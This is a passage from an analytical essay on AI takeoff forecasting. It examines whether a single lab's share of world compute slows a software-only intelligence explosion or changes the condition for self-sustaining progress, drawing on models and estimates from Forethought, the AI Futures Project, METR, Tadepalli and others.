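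In their results, a tenfold cut in training compute lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a model that would have scored 50% scores about 31%. Shared algorithms gave the industry a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024. At that pace, making up for a tenfold compute shortage takes about two years, which fits the waits in the table.

But within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of each unit of compute as one at the 10th percentile. A lab with a tenth of the chips could close the gap with one unusually efficient model. Mertens and his colleagues found the largest efficiency gains in small models, though, and few of them at the frontier. Their compute figures are based only on the number of parameters and training tokens, so they leave out much of the compute that developers now use for reinforcement learning, in which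 a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the role of training compute more directly by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same and mainly the compute differs. A straight line relating the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of task length explained 91% of the variation within these families, and 95% after they adjusted for models that had too little training data for their size. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, so extra compute may help less at that scale, in which case a lab with a small share of world compute would lose less by training on fewer chips.

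A calculation should include the extra wait only if it estimates the date of the first milestone from world compute. Forecasters usually extrapolate that date from models that companies trained on their own chips, so the trend already reflects each company's limited share of compute. The wait is also unnecessary in a calculation that assumes one lab has an Automated Coder and estimates only how long the rest of the takeoff lasts.

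### Forecasts that already assume one company

Multiplying the AI Futures Model's takeoff times by a slowdown factor of 3.5 or 6 would count the compute limit twice. The model simulates a single AI project, and its developers list the ability to account for growth in that project's compute among its advantages over Forethought's model. Its forecasts therefore already include the effects of having only part of the world's chips. The same applies to Gan's 18 months, which comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate.

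In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters added training runs to their forecasting model. Previously, a better algorithm made the simulated AI more capable immediately, with no time spent training a new AI. The model now simulates the leading AI's training run. According to the project, this makes takeoff somewhat slower, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* specifies that very fast takeoffs become less likely. The change also lets the forecasters estimate the effect of a policy that reduces the compute available for AI development, which is the same kind of calculation as replacing the world total with one lab's share.

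In that update, the three forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. They also differed somewhat on takeoff. Halstead capped some simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years because the model does not account for the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production. Lifland shortened his takeoff forecasts for similar reasons. Both adjustments matter most for long takeoffs, and so for labs with a small share of world compute.

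These dates were soon outdated. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

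Several methods support the new dates. If AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at its recent pace, it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher level by July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date was February 2027. They published quickly, warned that the modeling might contain errors, and could not determine why the model had been so far off.

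All of these dates describe companies that each had about a tenth of the world's compute or less at the end of 2025. The slowdown factor can still be applied to these forecasts in reverse, to estimate how long a single project with all the world's chips would take. If a company with a 10% share would need six months to get from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, that project would need about one month, plus any time spent waiting for experiments that have to run in sequence.

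## Does the slowdown survive if the model is refitted to one developer's own record?

The slowdown mostly disappears if the smaller chip count only corrects an earlier overestimate of the lab's chips, but it survives if the lab loses chips. Modelers fit part of every takeoff model so that past inputs reproduce past progress. If a lab has had a fifth of the world's chips all along, it made its past progress with that fifth, so a forecaster who lowers the chip count also has to raise the estimate of how much progress each chip yields.

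### The constant in the law

To turn research effort into a rate of progress, the law of software progress needs a constant, a:

growth rate of S = a × R ÷ S^β

Nobody can measure the constant *a* directly, so modelers pick the value at which known inputs give the observed progress. Forethought's paper on the size of a software explosion, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, has four such constants, and growth rates at the start of the simulation determine them jointly. Tadepalli explains that there is no better way because technology has no natural units, so modelers can learn from the data only how fast it grows compared with the inputs.

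Replacing world compute with one lab's share can mean two things. In a cut, the lab loses chips and the parameter a keeps its value. In a refit, the lab never had the other chips, so the modeler raises a until the lab's own inputs reproduce its progress. A cut is like a factory dismissing 400 of its 500 workers, which lowers production. A refit is like correcting the books of a factory that listed 500 workers but only ever had 100. The correction makes each worker look five times as productive, but the factory makes as many cars as before.

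Setting S to 1 today gives a = g₀ ÷ R₀, where g₀ is the current growth rate and R₀ is the effort behind it. When AIs take over the research, effort jumps to R₁ and the growth rate becomes g₀ × R₁ ÷ R₀. With Forethought's median values, research effort is the number of researchers to the power 0.3 times experiment compute to the power 0.3. The lab has the same experiment compute just before and just after the AIs take over, so it cancels:

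initial speed-up = (AI copies ÷ people they replace)^0.3

This version assumes that each copy works as fast and as well as a person. The lab's share of world compute affects the number of copies but not today's speed, which is whatever the lab has achieved.

The developer's share of compute isn't used later in the simulation either. Forethought's program takes four inputs: software's initial doubling time, the returns to further research, the penalty for working in parallel, and the limit on how far software can improve. It calculates each doubling time from the one before, without using the number of chips.

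### An illustrative lab

Suppose the whole field has 10,000 researchers, and one lab has 10% of them and 20% of the chips (shares invented for illustration). In the middle case worked out earlier, the world's chips would run 4.7 million copies, or 470 for each researcher replaced. The lab's chips would run 940,000 copies for its 1,000 researchers, or 940 each, twice the ratio for the whole field.

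| Constant fitted to | Chips used after automation | Speed of software progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field | World total | 6.3 |
| The whole field | The lab's 20% | 2.4 |
| The lab's own record | The lab's 20% | 7.8 |
| The lab's own record | World total | 20 |

The second row shows the cut, which slows research 2.6-fold compared with the first. The third row shows the refit, where the lab's speed-up is larger than the field's because the lab has more chips per employee. The fourth row mistakenly uses the lab's own inputs to explain the past but everyone's chips to predict the future. This overstates the lab's speed 2.6-fold, so the slowdown factor is the right correction here.

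The second and third rows give different values for the lab's current pace of software progress. With the field's constant, a lab with 10% of the people and 20% of the chips should be improving its software at only 31% of the field's pace. Automation multiplies that by 7.8, to 2.4 times the field's current pace. If the lab is keeping up with the field today, either its people and chips are about three times as productive as the model implies, or it gets much of its progress from other labs. A refit assumes that the lab produced all of its progress itself.

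The refitted speed-up also depends on who counts as a researcher. Eth and Davidson's count may include hundreds of thousands of people. In a field of 200,000, a lab with 1,000 researchers would have 0.5% of the researchers. If it also had 10% of the chips, it would have twenty times as many AI copies per person as the field, and its initial speed-up would be about 2.5 times as large. In METR's simpler model, where the remaining human work sets the limit, the number of copies doesn't affect the speed-up.

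### Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up

Forethought's model doesn't use a figure for world compute, so there is none to replace with one developer's share. Davidson and Houlden simulate the scenario that Forethought's interviewers put to five AI company researchers, a 900-fold increase in research labor relative to one company's own staff. They also use a single company in their rough check that a lab could have enough compute for this. If the company ran AIs on as much compute as it used to train them, it would have the equivalent of a million people, or a thousand for each of 1,000 employees.

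The initial speed-up is how much faster software would then improve than it did from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden collected estimates of it from several methods.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI company researchers guess the total | 10 |
| The same five guess each source of speed-up separately | 28 |
| Polls about losing compute, used for *AI 2027* | 21 |
| *AI 2027*'s list of specific gains, for an AI that automates coding | 5 |
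| The law of software progress with median values | 15 |

They chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. That is below most of the estimates because weaker AIs will probably have found many of the easy improvements already.

They also needed a recent pace of software progress to multiply by the speed-up. They shortened the eight- or nine-month doubling time for training efficiency to six months, to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halved it to three, because they measure software by the number of parallel copies and think a more capable model is worth more than extra copies. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling would take about 11 days.

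Software alone produces more than three years of AI progress within one year in 57% of the simulations, and more than ten years in 18%. The paper rounds these to 60% and 20%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace of software and compute together. Three years of progress takes four months or less in 41% of simulations, and ten years does so in 12%. Including the time needed to retrain models changes these results by no more than two percentage points. In a version where the speed-up builds over five years and some other inputs are more optimistic, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32%.

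Under the refit reading, a lab's share of world compute gives no reason to change these results. A real cut in compute would change them only a little, because the range for the initial speed-up is already 16-fold wide. Doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion twice as fast, so a 2.6-fold slowdown makes it take 2.6 times as long. The 41% chance of three years of progress within four months becomes a 41% chance within ten and a half months. The chance of that much progress within a year falls from 57% to somewhere between 41% and 57%. If smaller training runs make the slowdown 3.5-fold, the one-year chance is slightly below 41%.

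### Guesses from a handful of people

Critics object that the paper's mathematics makes the forecast look better supported than it is. Two of the five estimates in the table come from the same five employees, and two more come from the guesses and small polls behind *AI 2027*. Critics also see little reason for the paper's limit on how far software can improve, because its ranges for individual gains don't rule out much larger ones.

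Davidson defends using several methods to estimate each input, and argues that a simple simulation lets other people try their own numbers. He concedes the limit on software improvement is the most speculative part. When he allowed software to improve another million-fold beyond the efficiency of human learning, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. Forethought says the model's exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted" and presents it as a rough calculation.

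For a lab with a small compute share, the objection about the five employees matters more than the one about the limit. The employees estimated the speed-up relative to their own companies' current pace. That pace already reflects each company's limited supply of chips, but it also reflects whatever the company learned from papers, rival products and new hires. Copies of its own staff wouldn't necessarily speed up that learning.

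### Which reading fits which use

A policy that takes chips away from a lab cuts its compute but leaves its people and methods the same, so the constant should stay the same too, and the slowdown factors for longer milestones apply. The relevant share, s, is the fraction of its own chips that the lab keeps. A lab that keeps a fifth of its chips has s = 0.2 whether it began with 10% or 30% of the world total.

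A forecast that starts from one lab's recent speed, like the AI Futures Model's, needs no correction for the lab's share of world compute. Neither does a forecast from Whitfill and Wu's model, which gives each firm its own algorithms, compute and labor. But the start date matters, because Davidson and Houlden's eightfold speed-up is relative to 2020–2024, and METR estimates that Anthropic had already roughly doubled its pace by late 2026. If its software progress has sped up as much, only about a fourfold speed-up remains, and multiplying today's pace by eight would count the earlier gain twice.

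*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, is an economy-wide model that links research on hardware and software to investment in chips and to economic output. The AI Futures Project's model calculates software progress from automation, compute for experiments and compute for running AIs. A model of this kind, fitted to the whole field's inputs and progress, can estimate how fast the industry would move if its discoveries spread freely. Given one lab's chips and the same constant, it instead estimates how fast that lab would move if it learned nothing from anyone else.

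Some calculations depend only on growth rates, so two labs whose staff and chips grow at the same rates get the same result, even if one is ten times larger. One example is Davidson's *Speed-up calculator*, which estimates the effect of automating research when the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate by itself and compute keeps growing. It compares how fast the automated workforce would grow with how fast the human one grows today. Davidson's quick guesses give a 3.3-fold speed-up in software progress and a 2.1-fold speed-up in AI progress overall.

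Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also start from an observed pace in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They take a recent estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, calculate that each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their calculation doesn't include a jump in speed when the AIs take over, although they estimate that one developer could run millions of researcher-equivalents in place of its thousands of employees. Including the jump would shorten the 17 months, and the size of the jump would depend on the number of AI copies per person.

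### What would show how much progress a lab made itself

The illustrative lab's AIs multiply its own contribution by 7.8. If the lab produced all of its recent progress, its software would improve 7.8 times as fast as today. If it produced only the 31% that the field's constant implies, its own contribution would rise to 2.4 times today's total pace. If the other 69%, which comes from outside the lab, kept arriving at the old rate, the total would be about 3.1 times today's pace. Outside discoveries could speed up if other labs also automate their research, or become less useful if this lab gets far ahead.

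Evidence suggests that labs share much of their progress, but it doesn't give a percentage. Mertens and colleagues traced a 7.5-fold gain to shared algorithms. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by four months. Ideas spreading quickly could explain the short gap, but developers could also find the same ideas separately or train their models on a rival's outputs.

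Comparing labs would be a better test. If each lab depends mainly on its own research, then the labs whose staff and experiment compute grow fastest should also improve their software fastest. If they mostly share ideas, their software should improve at similar rates even when their staff and compute grow at different rates. Outsiders can't run this comparison well because they don't know how much staff and experiment compute each lab has. Chan and colleagues point out that one set of estimates counts researchers by the number of people who publish papers in a field. Depending on how broadly the field is defined, that count can leave out people whose work contributed or include people whose work didn't.

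Other calibrations combine one group's inputs with another group's progress. Tadepalli measures research input by the growth of staff at leading labs, about 2.4 times a year, and takes progress mostly from industry-wide data, including the falling price of running open models. The two measures also cover different periods, which he acknowledges makes their ratio mismatched.

Companies could supply much of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. METR (2026) calls the calibration in its researchers' paper with Cunningham "very loose" and points to a list of data that labs could release. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one is, but Tadepalli notes that it published only totals. A lab could make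 a similar list of the changes in its latest training method, record whether each idea came from inside or outside the lab, and train models without each change to measure how much it helped.

Such a list would still credit researchers with gains that depended on more chips, a problem Epoch AI also raises. A constant fitted to years of rapid compute growth would then be too high for a takeoff on fixed chips, even if the lab invented everything itself. To check, the lab could test its recent improvements on models the size of those it trained a few years ago. If most of the gains disappear at that size, the refitted speed-up is too large.

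## Does the condition for self-sustaining progress depend on how much compute there is?

The condition mostly doesn't depend on how much compute there is. Under the usual assumptions, progress speeds up by itself if better software adds to research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. A small share of the world's chips makes a takeoff slower but doesn't change this condition. Growth in a lab's compute does matter, because forecasters use it to estimate how strong the feedback is. The amount of compute also matters where the usual assumptions fail, and some of them probably fail.

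### Why the amount drops out

On a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, where r is the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research input. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary lab whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the one after that takes four and a half papers, four researchers finish it in just over a month, and the doublings keep getting shorter. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, they last three months and four and a half months, and progress slows down.

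A lab with five times as many chips would start with five of these researchers and finish each doubling in a fifth of the time. But its second doubling would still take three quarters as long as its first in the explosive case, and one and a half times as long in the other case.

The law of software progress gives the same result. Suppose research effort is a fixed power of the lab's total compute, K, multiplied by a fixed power of its software efficiency, so that R = K^θ × S^φ. The exponent φ measures how much better software adds to research on the same chips. Then

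growth rate of S = a × K^θ × S^(φ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if φ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = φ ÷ β is above 1. Compute multiplies the growth rate by the same factor at every level of software, so it doesn't affect whether growth speeds up. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − φ) times as long as the one before. Forethought's paper on the size of a software explosion uses a similar formula.

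Suppose that with all the world's chips the first doubling takes three months and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before it. If θ is 0.75, a lab with 20% of the chips takes 3.3 times as long for each doubling.

| Software doubling | World total (months) | 20% share (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Second | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| Third | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 5.1 |
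| Tenth | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Whole series | 15 | 50 |

The larger lab's series of doublings ends after 15 months and the smaller lab's after about 50. These totals assume infinitely many doublings, which is impossible in practice because software must reach some limit. But the first twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, take 99% of the time for both labs, so a distant limit hardly changes the totals. If each doubling took 1.25 times as long as the last, neither lab's progress would accelerate, and the larger lab's extra chips would not change that.

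The 0.8 factor means that each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, which is a steep assumption. Without a parallelization penalty, it corresponds to an r of about 1.5. With Forethought's median values, including an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so progress accelerates only gently.

### When people still do part of the work

This argument treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of freshman computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model, published in October 2026, instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and assumes that people can do every task but AI can do only some.

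AI improves in two ways in this model. Its capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is the research output that a unit of compute yields on those tasks. A 1% rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The number of human researchers and the number of chips running AI researchers both stay fixed. Progress then accelerates indefinitely only if both of these are above 1:

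efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

As before, λ is the penalty for working in parallel and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new parameter, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another.

Efficiency gains have the same effect as adding automated researchers. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI does plenty of work on the tasks it can handle, but research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, the lab has to spread a fixed amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

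The number of chips appears in neither condition, though it can affect how fast a lab progresses. If efficiency is the slower of the two margins, research effort eventually becomes proportional to the number of chips multiplied by their efficiency. A lab with a fifth of the chips and equally good technology then progresses 2.2 times more slowly if λ is 0.5, and 2.6 times more slowly if λ is 0.6. If capability is the slower margin, staff eventually becomes the only constraint, and two labs with equal staffs and equally good technology progress equally fast, however many chips each has.

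Tadepalli estimates both returns by dividing one growth rate by another. For efficiency, he combines four estimates into a growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Staff at the leading labs grows about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency returns are 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round.

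He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He uses the time people needed for METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

Both conditions hold at these central estimates, but the inputs are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of draws, capability returns in 85%, and both together in 49%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and they would fall below 1 if their central estimate were 6% lower.

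None of these inputs is a number of chips, so the result is the same for a lab with 10% of the world's compute as for one with all of it. But the calculation leaves out compute for experiments and training, which Tadepalli names as a major limitation. It also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some tasks.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress would end up if recent trends continued. Cunningham and colleagues, in September 2026, asked whether the feedback could already sustain itself. They multiplied the strengths of the feedback loop's three links. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

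return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

Each factor is an elasticity. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With those values, progress sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

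They estimated the actual speed-up per point from two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. At 9%, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by just under half, but it would have to double research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself.

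Even 9% is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their speed-up and engineering is only part of research. But the gain per point has been growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The survey also came before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, so the condition may now be closer to being met.

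In this calculation, how a lab divides its budget matters more than how large the budget is. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if the lab spends its money efficiently, the effort gained per index point equals the fraction of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much quality counts relative to quantity. Estimates of that factor from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a lab would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, which a small lab could do as easily as a large one. At 0.15, it could not reach the threshold at all. Anthropic's fraction was 12% in July 2026, which implies a gain of at most 4% per point.

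AI researchers might also run out of useful work. METR tested how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could still speed up training for about $2,500 per 1%. The agent result comes from a single run on a small problem. If larger projects follow the same pattern, a lab with few chips loses little, because extra AI researchers would have found almost nothing. The feedback needed for self-sustaining progress would also be weak in every lab.

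### The growth of a lab's share does matter

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They measure the growth of research effort as the average growth of staff, experiment compute and compute for AI researchers, weighted by the lab's spending on each. If a lab always has 10% of the world's chips, its compute grows as fast as the world's, so the size of its share doesn't affect the estimate. If its share is rising, its compute grows faster than the world's, and the same software progress implies a lower return.

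OpenAI's compute has recently grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Suppose software efficiency grows 3.7-fold a year and a forecaster estimates r from compute alone. Using the world's growth rate gives an r of 1.2, because 3^1.2 is 3.7. Using OpenAI's gives about 0.95, because 4^0.95 is also 3.7. The first estimate is above 1 and implies an explosion, while the second is below 1 and implies a fizzle, even though the lab's progress is the same in both cases.

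The example's result depends on the growth rate used for world compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a rate of 3.3-fold a year for the world's chips. If software efficiency grew fast enough to give an r of 1.2 at that rate, using OpenAI's growth rate instead would lower r only to 1.03, which is still above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues list only this growth rate for experiment compute, and they round it down to threefold a year in their calculation. It covers the total number of chips, and they give no rate for any single lab's experiments. If experiment compute instead grew fourfold a year and made up two thirds of research spending, the return to research would fall from 1 to about 0.85, and each index point would have to raise research effort by 18% instead of 15%.

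Cunningham and colleagues also left out the fastest-growing input, the compute used to run coding agents, assuming that it was still too small a part of spending to affect the average. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used this way had grown 100-fold in six months. As agent compute becomes a larger part of spending, measured research effort will grow much faster, and the estimated return will fall unless software progress speeds up too.

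OpenAI's growth rate gives too low an r if much of the company's progress came from ideas developed elsewhere.

AI labs' compute can't keep growing faster than the world's indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total. Within five years they would have about 80%, after which their compute could grow little faster than the world's. If software progress slowed at the same time, that would be evidence that it had depended on the labs' unusually fast growth in compute.

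A rising share also adds a second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI brings a company more revenue, which pays for more chips. A company can rent those chips away from other users, as Anthropic did when it rented a whole data center from xAI. A project that already had all the world's chips would have to wait for factories to make more. A lab with a small share can therefore accelerate in a way that the world as a whole can't, though the takeoff would no longer be software-only.

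### Published estimates of r

Most estimates of r come from fields where researchers have measured algorithms for years. Tadepalli compares his own with several of these, including estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Eth and Davidson collect others, most from Epoch AI.

| Field or method | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
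| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | | Eth and Davidson |
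| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Judgment based mainly on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1, and only barely. The highest figures are for algorithms unlike those in modern AI. Eth and Davidson urge particular caution about the estimate for algorithms in general, because they based its research input on programming jobs and computer science degrees.

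Eth and Davidson first estimated that r for AI software was about 1 to 4. This was higher than the estimate for computer vision because they thought better fine-tuning and scaffolding could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities by up to another factor of two. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a takeoff on fixed chips, because the historical gains came while compute was growing.

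Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two thirds of research spending. If research effort depends on labor and compute in proportion to their shares of spending, and only AI labor grows during a takeoff, then correcting for fixed compute cuts the return to roughly a third of the historical figure. Their central estimates fall to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision, and only the top of the range for language models stays above 1, at 1.07. The correction would be smaller if better software also let experiments use less compute. Forethought's 1.2 already allows for fixed compute, so applying the correction to it would count fixed compute twice.

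Compute affects the condition for self-sustaining progress mainly by being held fixed. This makes the condition harder to meet by the same amount whether a lab has all the world's chips or a tenth of them.

### Where the amount of compute comes back

The condition is independent of the amount of compute only if research effort is a fixed power of compute and r depends only on the level of software. Both assumptions fail in some realistic cases.

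A lab with less compute can run fewer AI researchers, but its human staff stays the same size. Suppose AI can do nearly every research task, so that total effort is the number of people plus the number of AI researchers. If AIs supply two thirds of the effort, software that makes them 10% more productive raises total effort by only 6.7%. Under Tadepalli's equations, progress then accelerates only if r multiplied by the AIs' share of the effort is above 1. That requires more than five AI researchers per person if r is 1.2, and about 14 if r is 1.07.

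In the middle case for the number of automated researchers, even a lab with 10% of world compute has 47 copies for each of the frontier labs' 10,000 employees, so it easily passes. The low case is different:

| Low case, with a human staff of 10,000 | World total | 30% share | 20% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers per person | 21 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Progress accelerates if r is 1.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
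| Progress accelerates if r is 1.07 | Yes | No | No | No |

A smaller share of compute can therefore determine whether progress accelerates at first. But software keeps improving even while its growth slows, and each gain adds AI researchers, so progress can still accelerate later. With r at 1.2, the lab with a 10% share would need a 2.4-fold gain in efficiency to pass the threshold, which is about a year's progress at the rate Tadepalli estimates. The problem is also smaller than the table suggests, because one lab employs fewer than 10,000 researchers.

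Experiments may have a minimum useful size. If researchers could learn only from tests 20 times larger than a Llama-sized run, a lab with 10% of the world's compute would finish about two every three months, while all the world's chips could finish about 20. The lab would have to focus on ideas that work in small tests, and would use those up sooner. It is uncertain how often experiments have such a minimum. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from experiments with less than a thousandth of its compute.

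Some algorithms also help large models more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Dividing these rates by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff gives an r of 1.07 at frontier scale and 0.47 at small scale. A lab with a tenth of the world's compute would probably fall between them. The comparison is crude, since the same researchers worked at both scales.

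Cunningham and colleagues show what this could do to a takeoff by changing the formula for capability. The usual formula multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T. Their extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the lab gets more chips. If A is 20, a lab with a T of 100 can still improve its capability fivefold through software, but a lab with a T of 20 has already reached its limit and cannot have a software-only takeoff, however good its researchers are. The larger lab's final capability is 25 times the smaller lab's.

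The truth is probably less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because their growing compute gave them a reason to look for such algorithms and the means to test them. A lab with a fixed number of chips would look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as academic labs do now. But a small lab may find that others have already made the easy discoveries at its scale, because a larger lab with fast-growing compute passed through that scale some time ago. Epoch AI says the net effect on the chance of an explosion is unclear, because some earlier analyses also underestimated how fast software was improving.

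Training time slows a small lab more than a large one but doesn't by itself change the condition. If capability builds up through a flow of training compute, its growth rate is proportional to E^((φ − β) ÷ (1 + β)), where E is effective compute and better models raise research effort with the exponent φ. This rate rises only if φ is above β, whatever the lab's compute, but progress accelerates more gently than it would without training. Progress can keep accelerating only while training runs keep getting shorter, so it stops accelerating if they reach a minimum length. In an example from Eth and Davidson, algorithms become 30 times more efficient, and the lab uses a factor of three to shorten its training run and a factor of ten to train a better model.

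Software efficiency also has a limit, and a lab with less compute must get closer to it to reach the same capability. Forethought's paper puts the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate research. In its model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. A lab that trains on a tenth of the compute needs software ten times as efficient to automate research, so it starts takeoff with one order of magnitude less room to improve and a lower r.

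The table shows r at the start of the takeoff, if it would be 1.2 for a lab with all the world's chips.

| Distance to the software limit | World total | 30% share | 20% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.13 |

With the nearest limit, a lab with 10% of the world's compute starts exactly at the threshold of r = 1, and its progress begins to slow immediately. With the farthest limit, its r falls only a little. A lab that trained for longer could automate research with less efficient software and would keep more of its r. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in r. A lab's share of compute could determine whether its progress is self-sustaining only if r is already close to 1, as several of the central estimates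 are.
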